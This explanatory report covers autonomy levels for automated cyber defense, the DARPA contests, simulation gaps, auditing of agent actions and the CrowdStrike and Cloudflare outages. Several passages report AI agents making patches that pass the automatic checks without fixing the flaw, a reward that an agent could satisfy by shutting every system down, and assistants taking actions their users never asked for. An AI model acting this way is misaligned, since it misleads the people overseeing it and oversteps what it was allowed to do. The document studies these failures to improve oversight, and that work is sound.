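*Consequence* is how much harm the action does if it is wrong. *Reversibility* is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo the action. Ghanem considers this the most important of the five because it "converts an error into a cost". *Time-criticality* is the ratio of decision window to review time, as defined earlier. *Verifiability* is whether something independent of the acting model can check the property that matters. *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker can shape the information behind the action, or whether the action alters the defense itself, for example by changing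 a detection threshold.

Verifiability is the least obvious of these, and Ghanem offers a way to measure it when the checker is a model. The method compares how often the checker misses the acting model's own errors with how often it misses errors that someone else planted. If it misses 30% of the model's own errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is three, and the checker shares many of the acting model's blind spots. A ratio near one indicates independence. By this standard, agreement between two detection engines at QNET would be weaker evidence than it looks if both had learned from the same past incidents.

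The criteria determine the highest permitted level of autonomy. At L0 a person does the work, and the levels above it are as follows.

| Level | What the software may do | When Ghanem allows it |
|---|---|---|
| L1, advisory | Propose an action that a person then decides on and takes | No good independent check exists, and either the consequence is high or an attacker can shape the inputs |
| L2, in the loop | Prepare an action and take it after a person approves | The action is serious or hard to undo, and there is time for an informed review |
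| L3, on the loop | Act alone inside an envelope while a person can stop it | A person could not review in time, and the action is reversible or independently checkable; or the action meets every L4 condition except one |
| L4, out of the loop | Act alone, with people informed afterwards or not at all | The action is quickly reversible, does little harm if wrong, is independently checkable and gives an attacker little influence |

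Suppose an attacker is trying stolen passwords from one network address at 50 a second. They would try 12,000 during a four-minute review. A ten-minute block on the address stops these attempts immediately. If the address turns out to belong to a mobile network, some customers can't log in until the block expires. Ghanem puts this action at L3, with limits on its duration and rate.

The attacker chooses where the traffic comes from, so adversarial exposure is high, and if there is no good independent check, the action also fits the table's description of L1. Ghanem does not say which row should apply when both fit. Treating a reliable expiry as decisive seems reasonable for a ten-minute block, but less so for one that lasts a week.

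Ghanem allows L3 for isolating a production machine only where someone has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise a person must approve. Restoration matters because the time it takes determines the cost of a false alarm. Suppose a server takes $30,000 of orders an hour, and waiting during an attack would add $100,000 of damage. If staff can restore the server 20 minutes after a false alarm, the mistake costs $10,000, and the software should isolate the server whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 9%. If the server does not restart properly and the repair takes two days, the mistake costs $1.44 million, and the threshold rises to about 94%.

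The action and the button that reverses it are the same in both cases, but the reversal works in only one of them. A company that has never tried the reversal doesn't know which threshold applies. Even a successful reversal restores only the connection, not the orders lost in the meantime. The same 20 minutes would cost perhaps $20 on an office laptop, which helps explain why Microsoft started with workstations.

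Wiping an infected machine's disk removes the intruder's software, but it also destroys any files without a backup and much of the evidence of what happened. Ghanem does not discuss this case, but under the criteria the action fairly clearly reaches L2 at most, because its consequence is high and its reversibility is low. If the attacker could have shaped all the evidence of infection, it drops to L1.

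Read literally, though, the table allows an action at L3 if it is urgent and either reversible *or* independently checkable. Software can check very reliably whether a disk holds an exact copy of known malware, so in an emergency the table would seem to let it erase the disk without anyone's approval. Ghanem's own definition of L3 is safer to adopt because it restricts the envelope to reversible actions of limited consequence.

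Wiping a compromised machine is almost never urgent, because isolating it first stops the intruder from using it to reach anything else. Isolation also leaves time to copy the disk, so that the wipe can be reversed. Copying one terabyte at 200 megabytes a second takes about 83 minutes, which gives a person time to decide whether to wipe the machine at all.

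## What did testing in isolation show before systems were trusted?

Setting an action envelope requires some facts that only trials can provide, such as how often a trigger will misfire and whether a server will restart properly after software has cut it off. Trials on the network a company depends on could cause the damage the envelope is meant to limit, so developers start on a separate network where mistakes do little harm.

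This kind of isolation ends when the test ends. A sandbox can also confine a program while it does its real work, which may suit a coding agent that needs only one folder. It suits an agent that defends a network much less, because the agent must be able to reach a laptop to disconnect it. The main boundary around the agents that CSET envisions is the edge of the organization's network. Cyber defense therefore used isolation mostly for testing, and relied on the envelope once a system was live.

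### Seven machines in a sealed contest

The best-known test was the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. According to DARPA (2016), seven computer systems attacked and defended copies of the same programs for more than eight hours, for prizes of up to $2 million. The machines were air-gapped, with no network connection to the outside, so their builders could not help them. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes the event from the perspective of the winning team, Brumley's company, which built a system called Mayhem.

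Each system had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, write attacks that exploited them in its rivals' copies, and patch its own copies. One of the programs recreated the problem behind the Slammer worm. The programs all ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA created for the contest. It had no file storage, and programs could make only seven kinds of request to it, such as sending data or asking for memory. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the team that built the third-placed system, reports that many of the team considered this simplicity the main reason the contest was possible.

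### Scoring in place of a reviewer

A person who reviews a patch checks that it fixes the flaw, that everything else still works, and that the program hasn't become too slow. The contest measured all three automatically. For each program in each round, a system earned

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and was the lower of two scores, one for how well the program still functioned and one for its speed and memory use. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the system broke into. Because the factors were multiplied, a patch that secured a program by breaking it scored zero.

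Installing a patch also took the program offline for one round, which reduced its availability to zero for that round. Ignoring points for attacking, a program with ten rounds left earns 9 × 200 = 1,800 points if it installs a flawless patch. Without the patch, it earns 2,000 minus 100 for every round in which a rival breaks in, so patching raises the score only if it prevents break-ins in more than two rounds. If the patch also reduces availability by 10%, the program earns 1,620 and the patch has to prevent break-ins in at least four rounds. This is the act-or-wait rule in another form. Brumley writes that Mayhem might hold back a patch that added 5% overhead unless someone seemed to be attacking.

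The qualifying round in June 2015 had shown why someone other than the builder should measure a system's performance. *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company's system patched 94 of 131 programs in 24 hours. By the company's own measurements, the system scored 106 points, enough for second place, but its official score was 21.36, which put it ninth when only seven teams could advance. The company had estimated that even its worst patching method would add a median of 33% to processor use, but the official figure was 76%. Eight of the 94 patched programs no longer worked, and another 30 worked only partly.

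The official performance measurements also had problems. DARPA kept the formula secret, presumably to stop teams from tuning their systems to it. Team Shellphish found that identical, unpatched programs received noticeably different measurements from one team to another. Filtering network traffic added overhead that nobody could measure beforehand, so all but two teams avoided it. Many sites had responded to Slammer by filtering traffic, so the performance penalty probably discouraged some good defenses along with the careless ones it was meant to deter.

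### Third place for doing nothing

Mayhem won, although it did nothing useful for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds. *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest* (Zurier, 2016) reported that it crashed more than halfway through. An analysis of the published score data, *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016), attributes the idle rounds to Mayhem taking too long to receive data. Mayhem kept collecting points during those rounds because its programs were still running.

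fuzyll also calculated what a machine that never did anything would have scored. The answer was 258,500 points, against 270,042 for Mayhem and a theoretical maximum of 568,800. Only Mayhem and the runner-up, Xandra, beat the idle machine, which would have taken third place and $750,000. By the same figures, Mayhem had built up its entire lead over doing nothing by the thirtieth round.

The idle machine did well partly because the attackers were weak. fuzyll's totals imply that a rival had a working attack on a given program only about 18% of the time. In the ten-round example, a perfect patch breaks even at two break-ins in ten rounds, or 20%, so a system that patched everything would have lost points on average. The 18% estimate may somewhat understate the idle machine's risk, because an attack that arrived after every rival had patched would not appear in the data but would still have worked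 against the idle machine. Even so, the result shows how much a defense's score in a test depends on the strength of the attackers.

Mayhem then entered the human hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winner's 113,555. It was less than 2% behind the team above it and had been ahead of some teams on two of the three days. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, had predicted that any finish but last would be shocking. In DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the challenge "clear proof of principle" for defense at machine speed. That seems fair, since machines patched unfamiliar programs without help. But it gave a company very little evidence about whether to let Mayhem patch the company's own servers, which did not run DECREE.

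### Real software in 2025

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in August 2025, used real open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. The seven finalists' systems, built around language models, had to find and repair flaws but did not attack each other. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that each system ran for about 143 hours without human help. On its isolated network, each system could reach little beyond the contest's interface, the components needed to build the programs, and the language models.

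In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and produced accepted patches for 43 (68%). DARPA had first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the number to 63. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but the correction at the end of the announcement makes clear that it is a share of all planted flaws. The systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found. At the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The final totals pool the work of seven systems, so they probably overstate what any one of them could do.

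The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later put the totals at 25 found and 12 patched. The organizers can count the planted flaws that the systems missed, but nobody knows how many real ones they missed.

A patch took 45 minutes on average. That is far too slow to stop an attack in progress, but in 2016 DARPA cited estimates that such flaws typically went ten months before anyone found and fixed them. At that pace, a person can usually spend another hour reading the patch, and the contest gave good reasons to do so.

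Automatic checks on a patch typically rebuild the program, confirm that the input that used to crash it no longer does, and run the project's own tests. To find out how much these checks miss, Zhang and colleagues gave two simpler patching agents the crashing inputs for all 63 flaws. One agent, Claude Code, produced patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of those. For the other agent, they rejected 26 of 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping its repetitions, without fixing the cause. Another stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colors at the edges, which none of the tests covered.

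Both agents used a language model from February 2025. Current models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the checks would still miss those that remained. Most of the contest systems did better than the two simple agents. About 84% of the winning system's patches were correct, but for two other teams the figure was below a third, mainly because their systems submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs.

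Reliability decided the contest, as it nearly had in 2016. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, and gained most of its lead after close competitors had stopped working. The second-placed system showed no activity after the third of seven phases, and the third-placed system showed none after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. An afternoon's demonstration would have missed these failures. In a real company, they could be worse than having no automatic defense, because staff might believe the system was still working.

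### Training on simulated networks

Neither contest tested containing an intruder on a working network, which is the job that envelopes like Microsoft's authorize. Researchers have mostly studied that job on simulated networks, where they also train the defenders. They usually use reinforcement learning, in which a program observes the state of the network, chooses an action and receives a score for the result. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its choices to score higher.

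The CAGE challenges, public competitions that began in 2021, use CybORG, an Australian simulator. The second challenge simulated 13 computers. A defender received 62 observations about them and chose among 158 actions, such as monitoring the network, cleaning an infected machine or setting up a decoy. The winning entry used only 36 of those actions. CSET compares this with real networks, where ten computers with ten programs each and ten settings per program already give 1,000 possible actions. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) also notes that CybORG leaves out actions that human defenders can take.

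Simulation is attractive mainly because it is fast. CSET measured about four milliseconds per training step for the winning CAGE agent, so a million steps take a little over an hour. A defender in a real network that made one decision every 30 seconds would need almost a year to make a million decisions.

Simulators are fast because they leave things out. A simulated computer may be only a few variables recording whether an intruder controls it. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) lists what simulators tend to omit, including login delays, actions that only partly succeed, dependencies between services, and the habits of ordinary users.

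Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the *sim-to-real gap*. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) traces it to differences between the simulated network and the real one, and to a poor description of the task. Leaving ordinary users out of the simulation is particularly risky, because a defender can then learn to stop attacks in ways that also stop everybody's work. A badly chosen reward can have the same effect. As CSET points out, an agent told only to keep malware off all systems could succeed by turning them all off.

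### How large the gap is now

An intermediate step is emulation, in which real software runs on virtual machines. Du and Kiekintveld cite an early result from CybORG's developers, whose trained agents succeeded only 66% of the time in an emulated version of the simulated network. Moving agents between two simulators can be just as hard. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained attacking agents, one version of which won 99% of its games in the simulator it was trained in but 47% in another, even after they translated its observations and actions.

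The most informative test of defenders so far comes from Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026), in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained agents on two million simulated steps, then had them defend a network of 37 virtual machines against an automated attacker for two hours at a time. Simulated employees exchanged emails and opened files. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each machine added to the defender's penalty for as long as the attacker controlled it or the defender kept it out of service.

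Nyberg and colleagues compared two trained agents with doing nothing, a simple rule that reacted to every alert, and five people experienced in reading security logs. One agent's training included false alarms. The table gives average total costs with the simulated employees present, and lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker heading for one target | Attacker exploring widely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
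| No defense | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Rule that reacts to every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained without false alarms | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the exploring attacker, the better agent did better than no defense, although its results varied widely, and it led to three times as much combined damage and disruption as the people did. Against the attacker with one target, switching the agent off would have been better. The agent reduced the damage from the attack from 2,883 to 1,655 but caused 4,157 of disruption. A company would have to weigh damage from break-ins about 3.4 times as heavily as disruption for the agent to be worthwhile.

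False alarms caused most of the trouble. The better agent had trained with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the rate in the test network was 3.3% with simulated employees present. When Nyberg and colleagues removed the employees, that agent's cost against the single-target attacker fell to 3,214, and the costs of the other two automatic defenders roughly halved.

Only five people took part, and they had time to read the alerts because the attacker needed about two hours to reach its goals if undisturbed. The comparison therefore measures judgment more than speed, and people would have had no time to use their judgment in a 27-second breakout. Nyberg and colleagues still conclude that their approach is "far from being practical" for a real organization, mainly because it is sensitive to false alarms. There is little to compare their results with. They found earlier tests that both trained and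 evaluated agents on more realistic networks, but all of them used fewer than ten machines. *The MAL Simulator* (2026), which describes the simulator they trained on, calls such an evaluation "a major work in itself".

One way to narrow the gap is to skip the simulator. Du and Kiekintveld trained a defender for three days on an emulated network of eight machines. At one decision every five seconds, a single network allows about 52,000 decisions in three days, far fewer than the two million steps Nyberg and colleagues used. To compensate, the agent learned a model of how the network behaved and practiced within it. Its losses were roughly half those of two standard methods given the same computing power. But the attackers followed fixed scripts, and the users were still simulated.

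Microsoft's audit mode comes closer to real conditions because it tests new detectors on customers' actual networks without letting them act. This can reveal how often a detector would have acted on something harmless. Because no machine is isolated, it cannot show whether isolation would have stopped the intruder or whether the machine would have worked properly afterwards.

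## What can an audit after the fact catch?

Once a detector leaves audit mode and goes live, its decisions take effect. If nobody approves them individually, staff can check them only from the record the software leaves.

### What the record has to contain

Suppose software disconnected a laptop at 3:12 a.m., and its owner complains at nine. An analyst needs to know what triggered the software, what evidence it had, exactly what it did, which rule allowed that and how to reverse it. General security standards require less. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* restates a requirement from NIST, the US standards agency, that every audit record establish six things: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. The analyst could tell from those facts that the software had disconnected the laptop, but not whether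 it should have.

Microsoft's Defender logs its automatic responses in a more detailed table. Microsoft lists fields for the type of action, the products that supplied the information, the source and target machines, the account behind the malicious activity, and the ID, name, version and hash of the policy involved. (A hash is a short code computed from the policy's contents, so it changes if anyone edits them.) The version matters because the policy may have changed since the action, and an auditor who reads only the current version could blame the wrong one. The table has no field for how to reverse an action.

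CSET also proposes that autonomous defenses log the reasons for their decisions, even when they act faster than people can follow, partly so the owner can show that the actions were lawful and proportionate. When a fixed rule triggers an action, the reason is that an event met the rule's conditions. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such rule, so its log may contain what it observed and what it did without showing why one led to the other.

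### Repairing one error

In Defender, an analyst starts from the incident page, where a summary card lists the automatic actions and the devices, accounts and mailboxes they affected. Another tab shows when each action happened and which alert triggered it, and the analyst can filter it to show only the automatic actions. After investigating, the analyst selects the laptop and releases it.

The analyst has to look in the right place. Microsoft notes that its Action center logs past actions but does not show whether they are still in force, so an account listed there as contained may no longer be contained. The incident tab marks each policy as active or inactive. Another log records the traffic that Defender blocked because a device was contained, but not the containment itself. If the isolated laptop never tried to connect to anything, a search of that log would find nothing.

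Releasing the laptop does not repair everything. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter long AI tasks, treats effects outside the system as a separate problem because restoring the system does not undo them. If the owner missed a bidding deadline at eight, the bid is still lost. The study also describes cascades, in which one error influences several later events. Software that wrongly labels a server as compromised might also block every machine that contacted it, and an analyst who releases only the server leaves those machines blocked.

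### Correcting the rule and finding who answers for it

An audit can also show that the rule itself is wrong. Releasing the laptop then does little to fix the problem, because the software will do the same thing again. If the record includes the policy's version, an auditor can find every other action taken under it and check whether the laptop was a rare case or one of hundreds. For Defender, Microsoft is responsible for correcting the rule, and it says its experts keep reviewing the AI's decisions after release.

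A third use of an audit is to establish who is accountable for the error. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, from the US program that authorizes cloud services for government, reproduces a NIST requirement for irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for one, performed certain actions. For automatic defenses, it is easier to prove which process acted than to identify the person responsible. When Defender disables an account, for example, it acts by default as the system account of the server that manages logins, so the log identifies only a machine. The organization can trace the action to a person only if it also recorded who approved the rule. Ghanem would record who decided on each widening of an envelope.

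An auditor has to find every error to repair them all, but a single clear example may be enough to expose a bad rule. Reading a sample of the record therefore works much better for correcting rules than for repairing individual errors.

### How many actions to read

If a share r of all actions is faulty and an auditor reads n of them, chosen at random, then

$$\text{chance of finding at least one fault} = 1-(1-r)^n$$

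If a fraction r of an agent's actions are faulty, a random sample of n actions has a 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ chance of including at least one faulty action. When one action in a thousand is faulty, that chance is 63% for a sample of 1,000 and 95% for a sample of 3,000. The size of the whole record barely affects these chances, provided it is much larger than the sample.

The twenty agents in the earlier example together take two actions a second, or 172,800 a day. At 30 seconds per action, an auditor would need 1,440 hours to read them all, but 25 hours to read a sample of 3,000. About 173 of the day's actions would be faulty, and the sample would contain three of them on average. The auditor would very probably learn that something was wrong, but about 170 errors would remain unrepaired until someone used the examples to search for the rest.

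The formula assumes that each action in the sample has the same chance of being faulty, whatever the others were. But faults in automatic systems tend to cluster, because one bad update can cause all of them in an afternoon. An auditor who read 3,000 consecutive actions from that morning would find none. Sampling at random from the whole day mostly solves this, but an audit of Monday's actions still gives little assurance about an update installed on Tuesday.

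A log of actions doesn't show attacks that the software didn't respond to. To find them, an auditor has to sample the alarms that the software didn't act on, and even that misses attacks that raised no alarm.

### Faults that reviewers don't recognize

The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize a faulty action when they read it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks did not reveal. The participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. Self-described advanced programmers found and fixed 57% of theirs, and beginners 17%.

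If a reviewer recognizes a fault with probability d, the r in the formula becomes r × d. At d = 39%, reviewing the sample of 3,000 has only a 69% chance of catching a fault, and raising that chance to 95% requires reviewing about 7,600 actions. The 39% figure is only a rough guide to other audits, because those reviewers were checking code rather than disconnected laptops and had minutes per task rather than 30 seconds.

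Asking reviewers how sure they are does little to show whether they missed a defect. When participants missed one, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a clearer display of an agent's work helped people find errors faster and with more confidence, but not meaningfully more accurately. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

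Auditors probably miss a larger share of faults as faults get rarer, which is a problem when they audit a system that is usually right. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the same effect. An auditor looking for one fault in a thousand actions is looking for something even rarer than the targets in that task.

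An organization can measure how often an auditor recognizes faults by planting some that it already knows about. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this for approval queues, using made-up failures or replays of past near misses, and Ghanem would track the catch rate over time. Suppose a manager adds 50 planted faults to a sample of 3,000, and the auditor catches 20 of them and two real ones. The auditor apparently recognizes about 40% of faults, so the sample probably contained about five real ones, though the estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The estimate may also be too low, because planting makes faults far more common than usual, and the auditor may do worse without the planted ones.

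It is less clear whether planted faults make reviewers more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also produced more false alarms. The benefit may also be short-lived. In the programming study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task without faults came in between. The second group had only six people.

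### What happens before the review

An audit that begins half an hour after a fault appears begins 3,600 actions too late if the system takes two actions a second. How much harm this does depends on how many of those actions are faulty. Suppose auditors read a share s of all actions at random, recognize a fault with probability d, and read each sampled action T seconds after it happens. If the system produces f faulty actions per second, then the average number by the time someone recognizes one is

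$$\text{faulty actions before detection} \approx \frac{1}{s \times d} + f \times T$$

With one action in fifty sampled and 40% recognition, the first term is 125 faulty actions. If one action in a thousand is faulty, those 125 accumulate over about 17 hours, and a half-hour delay adds only about four more. If an update has made every action faulty, the 125 take about a minute, and the same delay adds 3,600. To catch a rule that misfires occasionally, an organization should sample more actions or get better at recognizing the faulty ones. To contain a rule that breaks completely, it needs faster review or, more reliably, a rate limit. Under the earlier cap of 20 disconnected laptops an hour, a half-hour delay can't lead to more than 20 wrongly disconnected laptops.

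Half an hour may also be optimistic. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code changes to public software projects. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones, perhaps because of a growing backlog. Those reviewers were deciding whether to accept code, so the wait itself did no damage, but an audit with the same delay would start 97,200 actions late.

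### Does sampling catch more than approving everything?

Ghanem predicts that auditing a sample of the actions an agent takes within set limits will have a higher "effective catch rate" than having a person approve each action, provided the volume of actions is high and the machine's error rate is fixed. Ghanem reasons that people stop checking properly when a system is usually right and the requests keep coming. Ghanem would consider the prediction refuted if approvers kept catching the same share of errors as volume rose.

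Evidence suggests that people review agents' actions less carefully as they do more reviews. In a test by Anthropic, people blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved 30.1% of agents' changes in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in later ones. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Better code from the agents could explain some of that, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

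By a simple count of faults caught, reviewing every action for approval still does better than sampling, even though its catch rate falls. Someone who reads one action in fifty and recognizes 40% of the faults they see catches 0.8% of all faults. Even the tired testers caught 5%, and they did so before the command ran.

Approving every action catches more faults only with enough staff. Approving all of the twenty agents' actions takes 60 people, while reading one in fifty takes 1.2. Per person, the sample catches about eight times as many faults. If the same 1.2 people tried to approve everything, they would have 0.6 seconds per action and would probably notice little. These catch rates come from different tasks, so the factor of eight is only illustrative, but Ghanem's claim looks plausible when both methods get the same hours of work. The claim also depends on the envelope, because catching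 an error late is worth very little if no one can undo the action, such as wiping a disk.

Turan simulated a reviewer who tires, and compared reviewing every action with reviewing about two thirds of them. When the reviewer stayed reliable for the first 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through under full review and 42% under partial review. Turan points out that this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation also chose which actions to review by their apparent risk, and the reviewer judged them before they were carried out, so it supports selective approval more than random audit.

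There is some evidence against replacing approval with rules when an agent takes few actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The share was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first wrote their own standing rules. But they had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and when asked, they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. The other 15 ran automatically under a rule. The study did not include an audit afterwards.

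No published experiment appears to have compared the two methods directly. A fair one would plant the same faults in the same stream of actions, give both groups of reviewers equal hours, and measure how many faults each group caught and how much harm each fault did before it was caught.

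## How have automatic defenses harmed the networks they protect?

Past failures give some idea of how much harm an automatic defense can do before anyone corrects it. Some defenses have broken a network on their own because of a faulty rule or update. Attackers can also deliberately trigger a working defense so that it shuts out the people it is supposed to protect.

The largest failure, which involved no attacker, occurred on July 19, 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services. VentureBeat reported that airlines canceled 5,078 flights worldwide.

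### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike's sensor software runs on customers' computers and checks for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent out updates to *Rapid Response Content*, which defines the patterns of behavior the sensor looks for, 10 to 12 times a day, mostly to everyone at once, according to Techstrong.it.

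CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the second route exists because this content has to respond to changing threats "at operational speed". The July 19 update hardly needed that speed. CrowdStrike described it as part of regular operations, and its purpose was to gather data on possible new attack techniques. A delay of a few hours would probably have done customers very little harm.

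The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike gave the sensor a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Each pattern had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied values for only 20. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every pattern had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never looked up the missing one.

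One of the two patterns released on July 19 required a particular value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to check that value, it read past the end of its list into invalid memory. In an ordinary program, such an error usually closes only that program. But part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed.

Several checks could have caught the mismatch, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The tool that built the sensor did not compare the two numbers. The automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field, and a stress test in March used a pattern that matched anything. The program that validated each new update checked it as if the sensor supplied 21 values. The sensor did not check the length of its list before reading from it. CrowdStrike said it trusted the new patterns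 partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked on customers' computers.

The automated tests, the stress test and the earlier releases all relied on the same wildcard, so together they provided little more assurance than one check would have.

CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the damage with a *staged rollout*, releasing the update to a few machines first and to the rest only if nothing broke. The sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of the relevant kind of activity, so the first few machines would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

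CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Over that time, 8.5 million crashes would average about 1,800 a second. The withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet received the update. The others already had the faulty file on disk, and because the sensor loads early in startup, they could crash again before downloading the correction.

GeekWire reported that someone had to start each affected machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the file. Microsoft released a repair tool the next day, but according to SecurityWeek, an administrator first had to put it on a bootable USB drive. If each repair took ten minutes, 8.5 million repairs would have taken 1.4 million hours, or a year's work for about 700 people. Ten days after the update, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

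The defense lacked a limit on how fast changes to it could spread. A staged rollout sets such a limit, just as a cap of 20 an hour limits how fast the sensor can disconnect laptops. An action envelope like the one described earlier would not have prevented the failure, because it restricts which computers the sensor may disconnect and for how long, and the sensor never tried to disconnect any. A lack of human involvement wasn't the problem either, since CrowdStrike's engineers write these patterns.

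CrowdStrike fixed the individual checks. The sensor now verifies the length of the list, and the tests try a specific value in every field. CrowdStrike also now releases this content to successively larger groups of computers, with a waiting period at each step, and lets customers choose when and where to install it. An executive described the gradual release to a congressional subcommittee, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Overhauls Testing and Rollout Procedures to Avoid System Crashes*. CrowdStrike later made reversal easier by adding a feature that detects when a computer keeps crashing and automatically switches it to safe mode, as CRN Asia's *CrowdStrike CEO* describes.

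### Cloudflare's outages

Cloudflare, which relays traffic to its customers' websites and filters out attacks, had a similar failure five years before CrowdStrike's. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) explains how one new firewall rule disrupted sites around the world for 27 minutes. At one point, Cloudflare had lost 80% of its traffic.

The rule was meant to detect cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page that other people open. It contained a search pattern that could require an enormous number of steps. Even a simplified version needs 23 steps to check "x=x" and 555 steps with 20 x's after the equals sign. Web requests are often much longer, and the rule used up the capacity of the processors that handled them. Cloudflare's distribution system typically delivered a change to all its machines worldwide in about 2.3 seconds.

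Cloudflare already used staged rollouts for its other software. A new version went first to a location that only employees used, then to some non-paying customers, then to three test locations with a mix of customers, and finally to everyone. This took hours or days. Cloudflare let firewall rules skip these stages so that it could respond quickly to new threats.

Releasing firewall rules quickly was sometimes useful. In May 2019, Cloudflare did so to protect against a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that attackers soon tried to exploit in large numbers. But the firewall team was handling about eight rule changes a day, and the July 2 change was not an emergency.

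Cloudflare did not yet intend the rule to block anything, so it released the rule in "simulate" mode, which, like Microsoft's audit mode, records what a rule would have done. This is a good way to find rules that would block the wrong traffic. But the rule still has to run, so simulate mode doesn't protect against one that overloads the processor. CrowdStrike's update also caused its damage while only gathering data.

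A colleague had reviewed and approved the change, the automated tests had passed, and there was a plan for undoing it. Graham-Cumming writes that everyone did everything "correctly" up to the release. The tests checked whether the firewall blocked the right requests, but not how much processor time it used. Weeks earlier, while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against excessive use.

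Cloudflare took longer than it should have to undo the change. The first alert came three minutes after the release, but the team suspected a new kind of attack and took another 15 minutes to identify the firewall as the cause. They then had trouble switching it off because Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own login service, which was down. Some engineers had also lost access because a security feature disables credentials that people rarely use. After the team switched the firewall off, customers' sites went without it for 45 minutes while the engineers tested a fix.

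Cloudflare then decided to release firewall rules in stages, as it did with other software, but kept a way to release them everywhere at once during an attack. Other settings could still change across the whole network in seconds. On November 18, 2025, an automatic update to the system that recognizes bots disrupted traffic for more than two hours. On December 5, another change caused an outage of about 25 minutes for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

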